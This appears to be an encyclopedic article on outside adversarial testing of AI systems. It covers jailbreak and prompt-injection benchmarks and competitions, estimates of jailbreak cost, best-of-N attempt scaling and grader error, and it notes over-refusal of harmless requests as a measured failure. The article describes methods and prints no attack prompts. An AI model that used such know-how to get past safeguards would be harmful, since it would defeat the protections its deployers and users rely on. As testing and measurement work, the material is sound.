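# Third-party adversarial testing of AI systems and the measurement of their output variance

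## What outsiders test, and what error risk means

Third-party testing of artificial intelligence is the examination of an AI system by people outside the company that developed it. These testers include government institutes, non-profit research groups, academics, insurers' assessors and businesses that buy AI products. Much of their work is estimating how often a system will fail and how bad the failures will be. One method is adversarial testing, in which testers send requests meant to make the system fail. Another is to send the same request many times and measure how much the answers differ.

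Third-party testing of AI systems is still new. Brundage et al. (2026) judged that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that safety testing depends on model companies cooperating voluntarily.

### Who tests from outside

The developer is the company that trains a model, and the deployer is the company that uses it in a product. One company may be both. A bank that buys a model and tests it before using it with customers is also an outside tester.

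Government institutes mostly want to know what a new model makes possible for criminals and hostile states, and whether anyone could keep control of it. In 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the British institute's tests, which cover chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous action, and the strength of safeguards. The institute thought the science was too immature for outside tests to certify a system as safe. Few of these institutes can compel anything. A speaker on Lawfare, a site on law and national security, at one point counted ten, of which only the EU AI Office was a regulator. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI in its newest notices), is part of the standards agency NIST. In 2026 it assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which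 anyone can download.

Specialist evaluators want to know whether a developer's account of its own risks is accurate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced models. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, though Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

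Academics look for patterns across many models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tested 15 models from three companies on the same tasks and found that two years of rising accuracy had made them slightly more dependable.

Customers care about how one product performs at one job. NIST (2026) names business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. For banks and similar firms, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs, a record of how often errors occur and how severe they are, and minimum acceptable results fixed before testing starts. Fixing the minimums first stops a buyer from lowering them after seeing the scores. Insurers' assessors need something closer to an expected loss in money. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), frontier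 AI is difficult to insure because there is no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks.

Outsiders do different kinds of work. Buck of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, separates generating facts (running a test and reporting the result) from analysing evidence (judging whether the facts support a conclusion about risk). Adversarial tests and repeated runs generate facts, while METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk was analysis. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by developers through the Frontier Model Forum, classifies the work by purpose. It says outsiders can confirm in-house results, try different methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks.

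### The model and the system around it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted to predict how a text continues. The public rarely uses a model on its own. A deployer adds instructions that the model reads before each conversation (the system prompt), tools such as a database search, and filters that block certain inputs or outputs. The model and these additions together form the system. A system that takes actions through its tools is usually called an agent.

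A fictional airline has a refund agent on its website. The airline is the deployer and bought the model from a developer. The system prompt contains the refund policy. The agent can look up a booking, pay a refund of up to $500 without human approval, or pass the case to an employee. A filter blocks any outgoing message that contains another passenger's details. An outside tester reaches the agent through the same endpoint, or network address, that passengers use. The tester has some dummy bookings and sees the agent's replies and whether a refund arrives.

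Changing any of these parts can alter the test result even if the model stays the same. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the software managing prompts and tools can significantly affect performance, and that filters can hide a model's capabilities. So the airline can learn rather little about its refund agent from the developer's scores for the model. This affects a lot of people, because most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that deploy it without building it, as Miriam Vogel of the non-profit EqualAI told Axios.

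Some risks lie outside even the system. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points to the procedures around a model, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Testers cannot determine this by sending requests to an endpoint, however many they send.

### Why the same request gets different answers

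A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the model uses the extended text to compute the next probabilities. One unusual draw near the start can therefore change the whole answer.

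The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that at temperature 1 the refund agent's model gives 70% to a token that begins an approval and 30% to one that begins a denial. The split becomes 84 to 16 at temperature 0.5 and 60 to 40 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so every passenger with that claim ought to get an approval, in the same words.

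In practice, the wording still varies. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He sent one open-weight model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

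The cause is rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order. A passenger's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. When He kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers came out identical, but in a separate speed test the modified software took 42 seconds at best on a job that normally took 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces similar differences to the number and type of chips. They are worst in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, so an early rounding difference can grow.

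An outside tester at an endpoint controls none of this, and often cannot set the temperature either, so the tester has to measure whatever variation occurs. Rabanser and colleagues had to leave reasoning models at their default settings because those models offer no temperature control. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, documents that the temperature setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

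### Error risk: how often, and how bad

A run is one execution of one test case, started afresh so that nothing carries over from the run before. A grader then decides whether the output counts as a failure. Many papers call the grader a "judge", and it may be a person, a program or another model. (The AI Security Institute has used models as graders, with marking guides written by experts, and calibrated them against human scores.) Failures divided by runs gives a frequency. Error risk combines that frequency with the harm that the failures do:

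error risk = probability of failure × average harm per failure

Rabanser and colleagues use this product, which they take from a 1981 formulation by Kaplan and Garrick. Some of their tests simulate airline customer service, including booking changes and refunds. A grader model checked each transcript for broken rules, such as a skipped identity check, and rated the severity of each violation as 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model they tested.

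The choice of severity scale can change how two systems compare. Suppose version A of the refund agent breaks a rule in 8% of cases, always with low severity, and version B in 2% of cases, always with high severity. On the Princeton weights they tie, since 0.08 × 0.25 and 0.02 × 1 both equal 0.02. But if a small overpayment costs the airline $20 and leaking a stranger's passport details costs $2,000, both invented figures, version A costs $1.60 per case and version B costs $40. A scale that counts the worst error only four times as much as the mildest is adequate for ranking research models but would be useless to an insurer.

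Even when harms are priced well, multiplying probability by severity to get a single number hides whether the risk comes from frequent minor failures or rare severe ones. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% can still get a respectable average, so Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* also keeps its measures separate. Aviation sets the permitted frequency of an error according to its severity, and the United States target for catastrophic errors is one per billion flight hours.

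### Can it, does it tend to, and do the safeguards hold?

People often run together three questions about a harmful output.

Whether a system can produce a given output is a question of capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy, in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. Testing whether it succeeds reliably takes more than one run.

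A system's propensity is its tendency to produce a given output. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's own risk report, distinguishes the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may show while completing them. A tendency can be harmful when it is too weak or too strong. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the example of risk aversion, where too little makes a model reckless and too much paralyses it. A refund agent could fail in either way, by paying everybody or by turning away passengers with valid claims.

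The third question concerns the safeguards: the refusal training, filters and monitoring that a developer or deployer adds to stop harmful outputs.

An answer to one of these questions does not carry over to the others. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure try to use tools they should avoid, found that general capability was largely unrelated to the tendency to act unsafely. Sometimes a good result on one question requires a bad result on another. The AI Security Institute may have to break a model's safeguards before it can measure what the model is capable of, in which case the capability test succeeds only if the safeguards fail.

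It is hard to tell from outside why an agent did not take a prohibited action. Suppose a tester asks the airline's refund agent for $400 back on a non-refundable ticket and is politely refused. The payment tool may not work for that type of fare, the model may have declined to use it, or the model may have ordered the payment and a filter stopped it. In the last case, the airline would pay if the filter went down. The tester sees the same reply in all three cases, but the airline can check its logs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* calls for a separate count of prohibited actions that an agent attempted and the controls blocked.

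### Three levels of access

How far a tester can get with such questions depends partly on access, for which Charnock and colleagues use three levels:

- With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and sees outputs.
- With grey-box access, the tester also sees some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each token, or can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen data.
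- With white-box access, the tester sees the weights and all of the model's internal activity.

The refund agent's tester has black-box access to the finished system, with every filter switched on. Deeper access lets testers draw more confident conclusions but exposes more of the developer's secrets.

### Hostile tests and repeated runs

A test battery is a set of test cases with rules for running and grading them. Testers use an adversarial battery to estimate how often the refund agent fails when somebody is trying to make it fail. They repeat runs to estimate its output variance, which is how much its answers or actions differ across runs, rewordings of the same request, or dates.

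An agent can do well on one measure and terribly on the other. For example, the agent might pay every claim backed by a certain kind of forged document. Its answers would be perfectly consistent, because it would pay the same forged claim a hundred times out of a hundred. A second agent might resist every attack in the battery but decide at random on honest claims that the refund policy covers vaguely, so that two passengers from the same cancelled flight get opposite decisions.

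An average success rate does not show this either. One agent might fail on the same 30% of tasks every time, while another fails on each task 30% of the time. Both score 70%. The Princeton researchers point out in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that only the first pattern allows a targeted fix. The airline could send the tasks the first agent always fails to an employee, but with the second agent it would not know which tasks to send.

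Researchers have tended to measure either how AI systems respond to attack or how much their outputs vary. The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues leaves out adversarial attacks, so a high score in it is no evidence of how a model handles attackers. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that when its experts attacked a model by hand, they usually tried each scenario once. A single attempt can show that a failure is possible but hardly how often it would recur. Progress on one measure also does not bring progress on the other. In the Princeton tests, larger models generally broke fewer rules than smaller ones, but the smaller models were often at least as consistent from run to run. The researchers suspect that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and does not always pick the same one.

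## Building a battery of adversarial tests

To estimate how often the refund agent fails under attack, a tester needs a set of attacks that represents a particular kind of attacker. Security engineers call a description of that attacker's aims and means a threat model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives it three parts: a criterion for a successful attack, a distribution of goals (what attackers ask for, and how often), and the conditions attackers work under, such as their resources and knowledge. The paper criticizes many published attack studies for going straight from a vague word like "safety" to prompts and scores without first defining a threat model.

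### From a worry to test cases

The airline's managers worry that people will cheat the refund agent, for example with a false excuse, a forged medical certificate or a claim on a stranger's booking. The agent could then make a wrong payment or leak a passport number, so the tester first specifies one failure, in which the agent pays a refund that the policy does not allow. Leaks would get a separate specification.

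Then the tester needs a criterion that two people would apply in the same way. "The agent fell for it" is too loose. A run might count as a failure if the money arrives and the airline's refunds manager, reading the written policy, would have denied the claim. Under this criterion, an agent that promises a refund and never pays it has passed. If the airline wants to count broken promises too, it has to say so before the runs begin. (Graders make mistakes even with a clear criterion, so Chouldechova and colleagues treat the criterion and the grader as separate things.)

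The cases also have to represent some population of requests. Suppose that, of the dishonest claims in the fraud team's records from last year, 60% gave a false excuse, 30% came with a forged document and 10% concerned somebody else's booking. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 2% of the false excuses, 10% of the forgeries and 40% of the claims on other people's bookings. Its failure rate would be 8.2% on a battery with the fraud team's proportions, but 17.3% on one with equal numbers of each kind. The tester can still write extra cases of the rare kind to study it closely, as long as the final average weights each kind by its share of the fraud team's records.

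Finally, the tester states what resources the simulated attacker has. An aggrieved passenger with a phone may try five times, while a fraud ring can send thousands of claims and keep using whatever works. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) advises testers to match the simulated attacker to the adversary in the claim they want to support. If the simulated attacker is too weak, the result only supports a claim about simple attacks, and giving it too many resources can exaggerate the danger.

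Some testers report the resources an attacker would need. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models, that is, getting past their safeguards to obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the testers did not reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

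Under the finished specification, the tests measure how often the refund agent pays a disallowed refund when a dishonest passenger, of the kinds the fraud team sees, has a chat window, a photo editor and five tries. Each test case needs a dummy booking, a goal for the attacker, any supporting documents, and the decision the policy requires.

### Four ways of producing cases

The simplest battery is a fixed set of prompts, which gives every system the same test. The prompts cost money to write but are cheap to rerun. Their weakness is that they don't change in response to a system's answers. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe a large fixed set in *AILuminate* and say that an expert who adapted to a specific model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers.

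Expert testers can adapt their attacks to the model's replies. The AI Security Institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single pattern of attack that works across many requests. According to OpenAI, it drew forbidden cyber content from the model across the malicious queries the company had supplied. Campaigns like this probe a model in depth, but they are expensive and their results depend on who takes part. They also produce fewer independent results than messages. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again from nothing, preferably with a different person.

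Another model can adapt the prompts instead. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary trial in which the company PRISM Eval used software that refines its own prompts, raising their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system often did worse on another, so a fixed list of attacks can unfairly favour one model over another. AI4I's *Jailbreaks and frontier models* (2026) describes a large automated campaign by a European laboratory against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

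The remaining option is to offer the public prizes for successful attacks. A competition attracts far more people than any testing team employs, and they bring habits and ideas that the organisers would not have thought of. But participants concentrate on the attacks they expect to win with, so their submissions are a poor guide to how often each kind of attack occurs in real use.

| Source of cases | Cost | Coverage | Repeatability |
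|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | High to write, low to rerun | What the writers thought of | High |
| Expert campaign | High every time | Deep, but on few weaknesses | Low, since it depends on the experts |
| Automated search | Set-up and computing time | Many variants, within the attacking model's abilities | Moderate, since a new search may find other attacks |
| Open competition | Prizes and a platform | Broad, but tilted towards what wins | Low for a single round, better if the format recurs |

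Testers often combine human attacks with repeatable tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) turned attacks from a public competition into repeatable benchmarks. The airline might do something similar on a smaller scale by hiring experts to attack the refund agent before launch, keeping the attacks that succeed, and rerunning them after every update.

### AILuminate

MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics, developed AILuminate. The 2025 version covers 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice, and each test consists of one prompt and one answer. It has 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half for official grading. In each category, some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright and others imitate a user who knows a little about safeguards and gives a misleading reason for asking, but none imitate an expert attacker.

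MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice prompts and keeps the official ones secret. It also hides the details of its grader, a group of models, because a developer could otherwise install the same grader as a filter and get a perfect score for a system that was not perfectly safe. The written criteria are precise but sometimes narrow. For example, an answer with medical advice passes if it carries a suitable disclaimer, and graders do not check whether the advice is right.

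Grades run from Poor to Excellent. A system is Excellent if at most 0.1% of its answers violate the standard. MLCommons sets the other grades relative to a reference score, which is the worse of the scores from the two best small models with openly available weights. A system is Good if its violation rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference. Good therefore means about as safe as a good small open model, and the thresholds change when the reference models do. On the scale that MLCommons published with its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a Good system may violate the standard in anywhere from 7.7% to 23.1% of its answers.

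For that benchmark, MLCommons tested 39 unnamed systems on plain prompts and on the same kinds of prompts with jailbreaks added. Thirty-five got a lower grade under attack, and none got a grade above Good.

The newest version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, came out in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight open-weight systems 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards, first plain and then rewritten with known kinds of attack. They implemented 12 attacks, all of which they keep secret, and left one out of the results because their grader could not handle it. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% with the plain prompts to 18.65% with the rewritten ones.

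That average hides a difference between the smaller and larger systems. The three smaller ones got worse by about 21 percentage points. If all eight count equally, the average change for the five larger ones was near zero. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, and Maple and colleagues do not know why. These systems may be robust, may have failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. The grader may also have made mistakes. With only eight systems tested, the difference between small and large is tentative.

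The AILuminate family now has 59,624 test prompts in total, and in *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, MLCommons counts 109 benchmarked models. The jailbreak tests are still only in English. Maple and colleagues also left out multi-turn conversations and agents with tools, and the refund agent involves both.

### Gray Swan's competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, has run public attack competitions since September 2024. Several of them concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. An attacker targeting the refund agent would hide them in an uploaded document.

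*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition sponsored by the AI Security Institute and several developers. Participants attacked 13 models through a web page, trying to cause any of 37 harmful behaviours, and saw at once whether they had succeeded. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so that a famous name or a place at the top of the list would not attract extra attacks. Excluding duplicates, 464 people made 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 (about 13%) succeeded. The organisers had switched off extended reasoning for most of the models to make the comparison fair, so the success rate does not describe those models as many customers run them.

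The contest is now held regularly. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in late 2025 and early 2026, and then in April, June, July and August. The partners it names are the British institute, several large developers and the American government's CAISSI, which it calls by its newer full name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The latest results on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* come from a competition that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 with 24 models. Attackers broke GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%. Comparing these rates with the earlier 13% doesn't show that models have improved, because the models, the goals and possibly the meaning of an "attempt" all differ. Comparisons within the November round are much fairer, though people who give up early on a model that is hard to break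 still affect its score.

Gray Swan also writes 17 benchmarks of its own and keeps the items private. In the chemical weapons benchmark, attacks broke GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% of the time.

### What spoils a battery

The best-known problem is contamination. A model can do well on test cases because they, or close variants of them, were in its training data. In safety testing, a model may learn to refuse particular sentences while still helping anyone who words the request differently. Kaur recommends reporting how much more often attacks succeed when they come from families the model has not seen. OpenAI prefers private or newly written tasks, and suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

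MLCommons keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. It also forbids developers from tuning their systems to the hazard categories, and the penalty is a permanent ban.

However, keeping test cases secret prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues could check one widely cited set of 160 "harmful" prompts because its creators had made it public. Each prompt was supposed to break a rule in the usage policies of the large AI companies. Some asked for tips on adult dating apps or how paid subscriptions work on adult websites, which no sensible reading of those policies forbids. Of the ten prompts on political activities, the researchers judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. The original study had concluded from this category that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially easy to attack on politics,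 but many of the attacks it counted as successful were probably reasonable questions that the models had answered.

Such prompts also reward the wrong behaviour, since a model that refuses them looks safer. A battery made up entirely of attacks has the same defect to a greater degree, because a refund agent that never pays anybody would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, addresses this by combining five sets of tests that include both harmful requests and harmless ones of the same type. Models are scored on refusing the harmful requests and answering the harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. This first version covers only harms that almost everybody condemns, to avoid arguments over borderline cases. The airline's tester should likewise mix in honest claims, including strange ones.

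Near-duplicates are harder to spot. If the tester makes 200 cases by changing the names and flight numbers in 20 templates, an agent that withstands one case will probably withstand the other nine from the same template, so the battery provides much less information than 200 independent cases would. The organisers of the injection contest removed duplicates by computing a digital fingerprint (a hash) of each attack, but that catches only exact copies, so an attack with one altered comma counts as new.

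Whole benchmarks can overlap too. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three underlying traits (how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context) explained most of the differences between models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to predict the full score, which would save a tester 97–99% of the cost. But predicting the average doesn't reveal the one strange request in ten thousand that goes badly wrong, which is often what an adversarial tester is looking for.

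Some test cases are broken, such as a dummy booking for which the payment tool never works. OpenAI treats such faults as a standard risk and wants testers to read samples every time they run an assessment.

### Test cases and real traffic

Kaur measured how closely two popular fixed prompt sets, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), resemble what people really type. She compared them with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, using two measures of similarity. One compares the words in two prompts and gives rare words more weight. The other uses a small neural network to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists.

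On both measures, the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Their average similarity was 0.19 to one another and 0.055 to the real queries on the neural measure, and 0.18 and 0.057 on the word-based measure. A model could therefore answer every benchmark prompt safely and still do harm on kinds of requests that the benchmarks do not contain.

The 9,089 queries are a sample of ordinary use, and people who write attack prompts do not intend them to look like ordinary requests. Kaur states that her comparison does not measure how far the benchmarks are from real attack traffic, which AdvBench might resemble closely or hardly at all. On two other measures of distance, she found the benchmarks about as far from each other as from the real queries, so some of the gap might appear between any two collections of prompts.

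Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging existing benchmarks. A deployer is better placed than an academic to collect such attacks. The airline has its own records of attempted fraud, although these include only the attempts that somebody noticed.

### Checking a pattern of failures

After the tests, the tester will want to know where the failures concentrate. The refund agent may seem to fail more often on long messages, in Spanish, or when a claim comes with a document. But anyone who compares enough properties will find a striking difference somewhere by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure called JANUS for checking a pattern before reporting it.

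The tester starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties, chosen without looking at the failures under analysis, and splits the cases into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, the tester takes the failure rate among discovery cases that have it and subtracts the rate among those that don't. If the agent fails on 30% of claims with a document and 10% of claims without one, the difference is 20 percentage points.

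To find out how large a difference luck can produce, the tester makes decoys. A decoy is a copy of a real property with its yes and no labels shuffled among the cases, so any link between a decoy and the failures is accidental. For any threshold, the tester counts how many decoys and how many real properties show a difference at least that large, in either direction, and computes:

estimated share of false findings = (L / K) × D / R

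Here L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, D the number of decoys that reach the threshold, and R the number of real properties that reach it (or 1 if none does). Say there are 10 properties and 200 decoys, and four of each reach a threshold of 25 points. About 10/200 × 4 = 0.2 real properties would reach the threshold by chance. Four did, so the estimated false share is 0.2 / 4, or 5%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this share at or below 10%. Properties that pass then go to the holdout set, where the difference has to point the same way and, in the researchers' own audits, had to reach at least ten points.

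Repantis and colleagues tried JANUS on ordinary question answering, with no attacker involved. They wrote 160 questions about tables and designed half of them to need a long chain of lookups. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65% of the long-chain questions wrong and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of which were versions of the difficulty they had planted. It confirmed none on samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks.

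The decoys were less useful than the holdout set. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, a standard statistical correction for testing many patterns at once, picked out the same six. The researchers also shuffled the errors so that every apparent pattern was false. With the smallest of their three samples, JANUS then selected at least one false pattern in 23% of trials on the discovery set, and the holdout check cut this to 8.5%. With the same holdout check, the rate for Benjamini–Hochberg was only 1.4%.

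Failing to confirm a pattern is weak evidence that there is none. In simulations with these sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point difference less than a tenth of the time. Its confirmation rate reached about 80% only when the difference was 36 points or more. A tester with 160 refund cases could easily fail to confirm any pattern even if the agent paid forged claims at a rate 15 points higher than other claims.

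## Counting failures: attack success rates and grading errors

Testers usually summarize an adversarial battery with the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that the grader counts as achieved within a stated number of attempts. The name is a little misleading because it suggests a share of attacks. Suppose the airline's tester makes 100 dishonest claims and tries each one five times, and the refund agent wrongly pays in 12 of the 500 runs, spread over eight claims. The agent failed in 2.4% of runs, but the attack success rate is 8% because the attacker achieved eight of the 100 goals. The 13% from Gray Swan's injection contest was a share of submissions, like the 2.4% here.

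Chouldechova and colleagues treat the attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attacker, given a goal from the threat model's distribution, achieves it under the threat model's conditions. Comparing two rates makes sense only if they estimate the same sort of probability. Often they don't, even when they share a label. One study uses "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one attack works, while another uses it for the success rate of the single best attack across all goals. If one attack works on half of the goals and a second works on the other half, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

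### How the rate grows with attempts

Say that one attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^K

A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, a 63% chance in 100 attempts, and a 98% chance in 392.

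Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison of two attack methods on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. The study reported success rates of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an established rival, and concluded that its own was more effective. But its method collected 392 answers to each request (eight under each of 49 sampling settings) and needed only one to succeed, which a scoring model picked out, while the rival got one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

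They then ran their own experiment with 100 harmful requests, sampling 49 answers to each under every setting. The success rate of a single attempt stayed near 0.2 in almost all settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but raised the success rates of others from practically zero to slightly above it, which greatly increased their chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts.

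A large study of 17 attack methods allowed each method about 50 attempts per request but tried the plain, unmodified requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and this succeeded on 83% of them. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two experiments used different graders, so the small gap between the top two figures means little. Llama 2 is also an old model, and some of the 160 requests were the harmless ones about topics such as dating apps, which inflates both figures. Still, anyone who proposes a new attack should show that it works better than repeating the plain request the same number of times.

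The formula applies to one request at a time, so putting an average success rate into it gives wrong answers. After five attempts per task, an agent that always fails on the same 30% of tasks has failed on 30% of them, while one that fails at random 30% of the time has failed at least once on 83%. Real sets of requests fall between these two cases. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that success across a whole set often grows much more slowly than success on any single request because a few requests have tiny chances of success.

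Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecast. They assume that the chances of success for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from n attempts at each request. The rate at a larger number of attempts N is then approximately:

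rate at N = 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α describes the hardest requests and is small when many of them almost never succeed. If an attack achieves 60% of its goals in 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. If every request were equally hard, the forecast would be over 99.9%. In tests, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on data from 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. An estimate of α applies only to one combination of requests, attack, model and grader, so a tester who changes any of these has to estimate it again.

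The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one attack against GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another with a single attempt but better with 15. The airline's tester therefore needs separate success rates for the aggrieved passenger who tries five times and the fraud ring that tries thousands of times.

### What grading errors do to the rate

All of this assumes that the grader is right. A real grader has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures that it flags, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. With one attempt per goal:

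measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. The true attack success rate is 50% for both systems, and the grader grades 80% of each system's outputs correctly. On system A, the grader has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, so the measured rate is 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46. On system B, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 30%, so the measured rate is 0.60. System A looks safer by 14 percentage points only because the grader's error rates differ between the two systems.

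In one study that introduced an attack, the graders often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based grader put the attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a model grader reversed the order, with 64% and 36%.

If the tester knows the grader's error rates, the formula can run backwards:

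true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates, on the condition that TPR exceeds FPR.

Suppose the tester has 10,000 single-attempt runs of the refund agent. The refunds manager can't read that many transcripts, so a model grades them in the manager's place and flags 120, or 1.2%. The grader catches 90% of real failures. The true rate then depends heavily on how often it raises a false alarm:

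| FPR | Runs flagged | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Real failures missed | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 120 | 70 | 50 | 8 | 0.78% |
| 1% | 120 | 20 | 100 | 2 | 0.22% |

Raising the grader's false positive rate (FPR) by half a percentage point cuts the estimated failure rate by more than two thirds. The true positive rate (TPR) matters much less. With the FPR at 0.5%, raising the TPR from 80% to 100% only lowers the estimate from 0.88% to 0.70%. When failures are rare, nearly all outputs are acceptable, so the grader has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm and only a few dozen to miss a failure.

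When failures are common, grading errors make the raw figure too low instead. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two kinds of error cancel when the true failure rate equals the FPR divided by the sum of the FPR and the miss rate. For a grader with an FPR of 0.5% and a miss rate of 10%, the raw figure is too high if the true rate is below 4.8% and too low if it is above.

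The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of attempts, by the same formula as the chance of a success. If a refund agent never paid a dishonest claim, and the grader had an FPR of 0.5% and made independent mistakes, the tester would still record a success on 2.5% of goals after five attempts and on 86% after 392. Real graders tend to repeat their mistakes on similar outputs, which would slow this growth, but a test that allows many attempts and stops at the first flagged output is still partly a search for outputs that the grader misjudges.

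### How reliable the graders are

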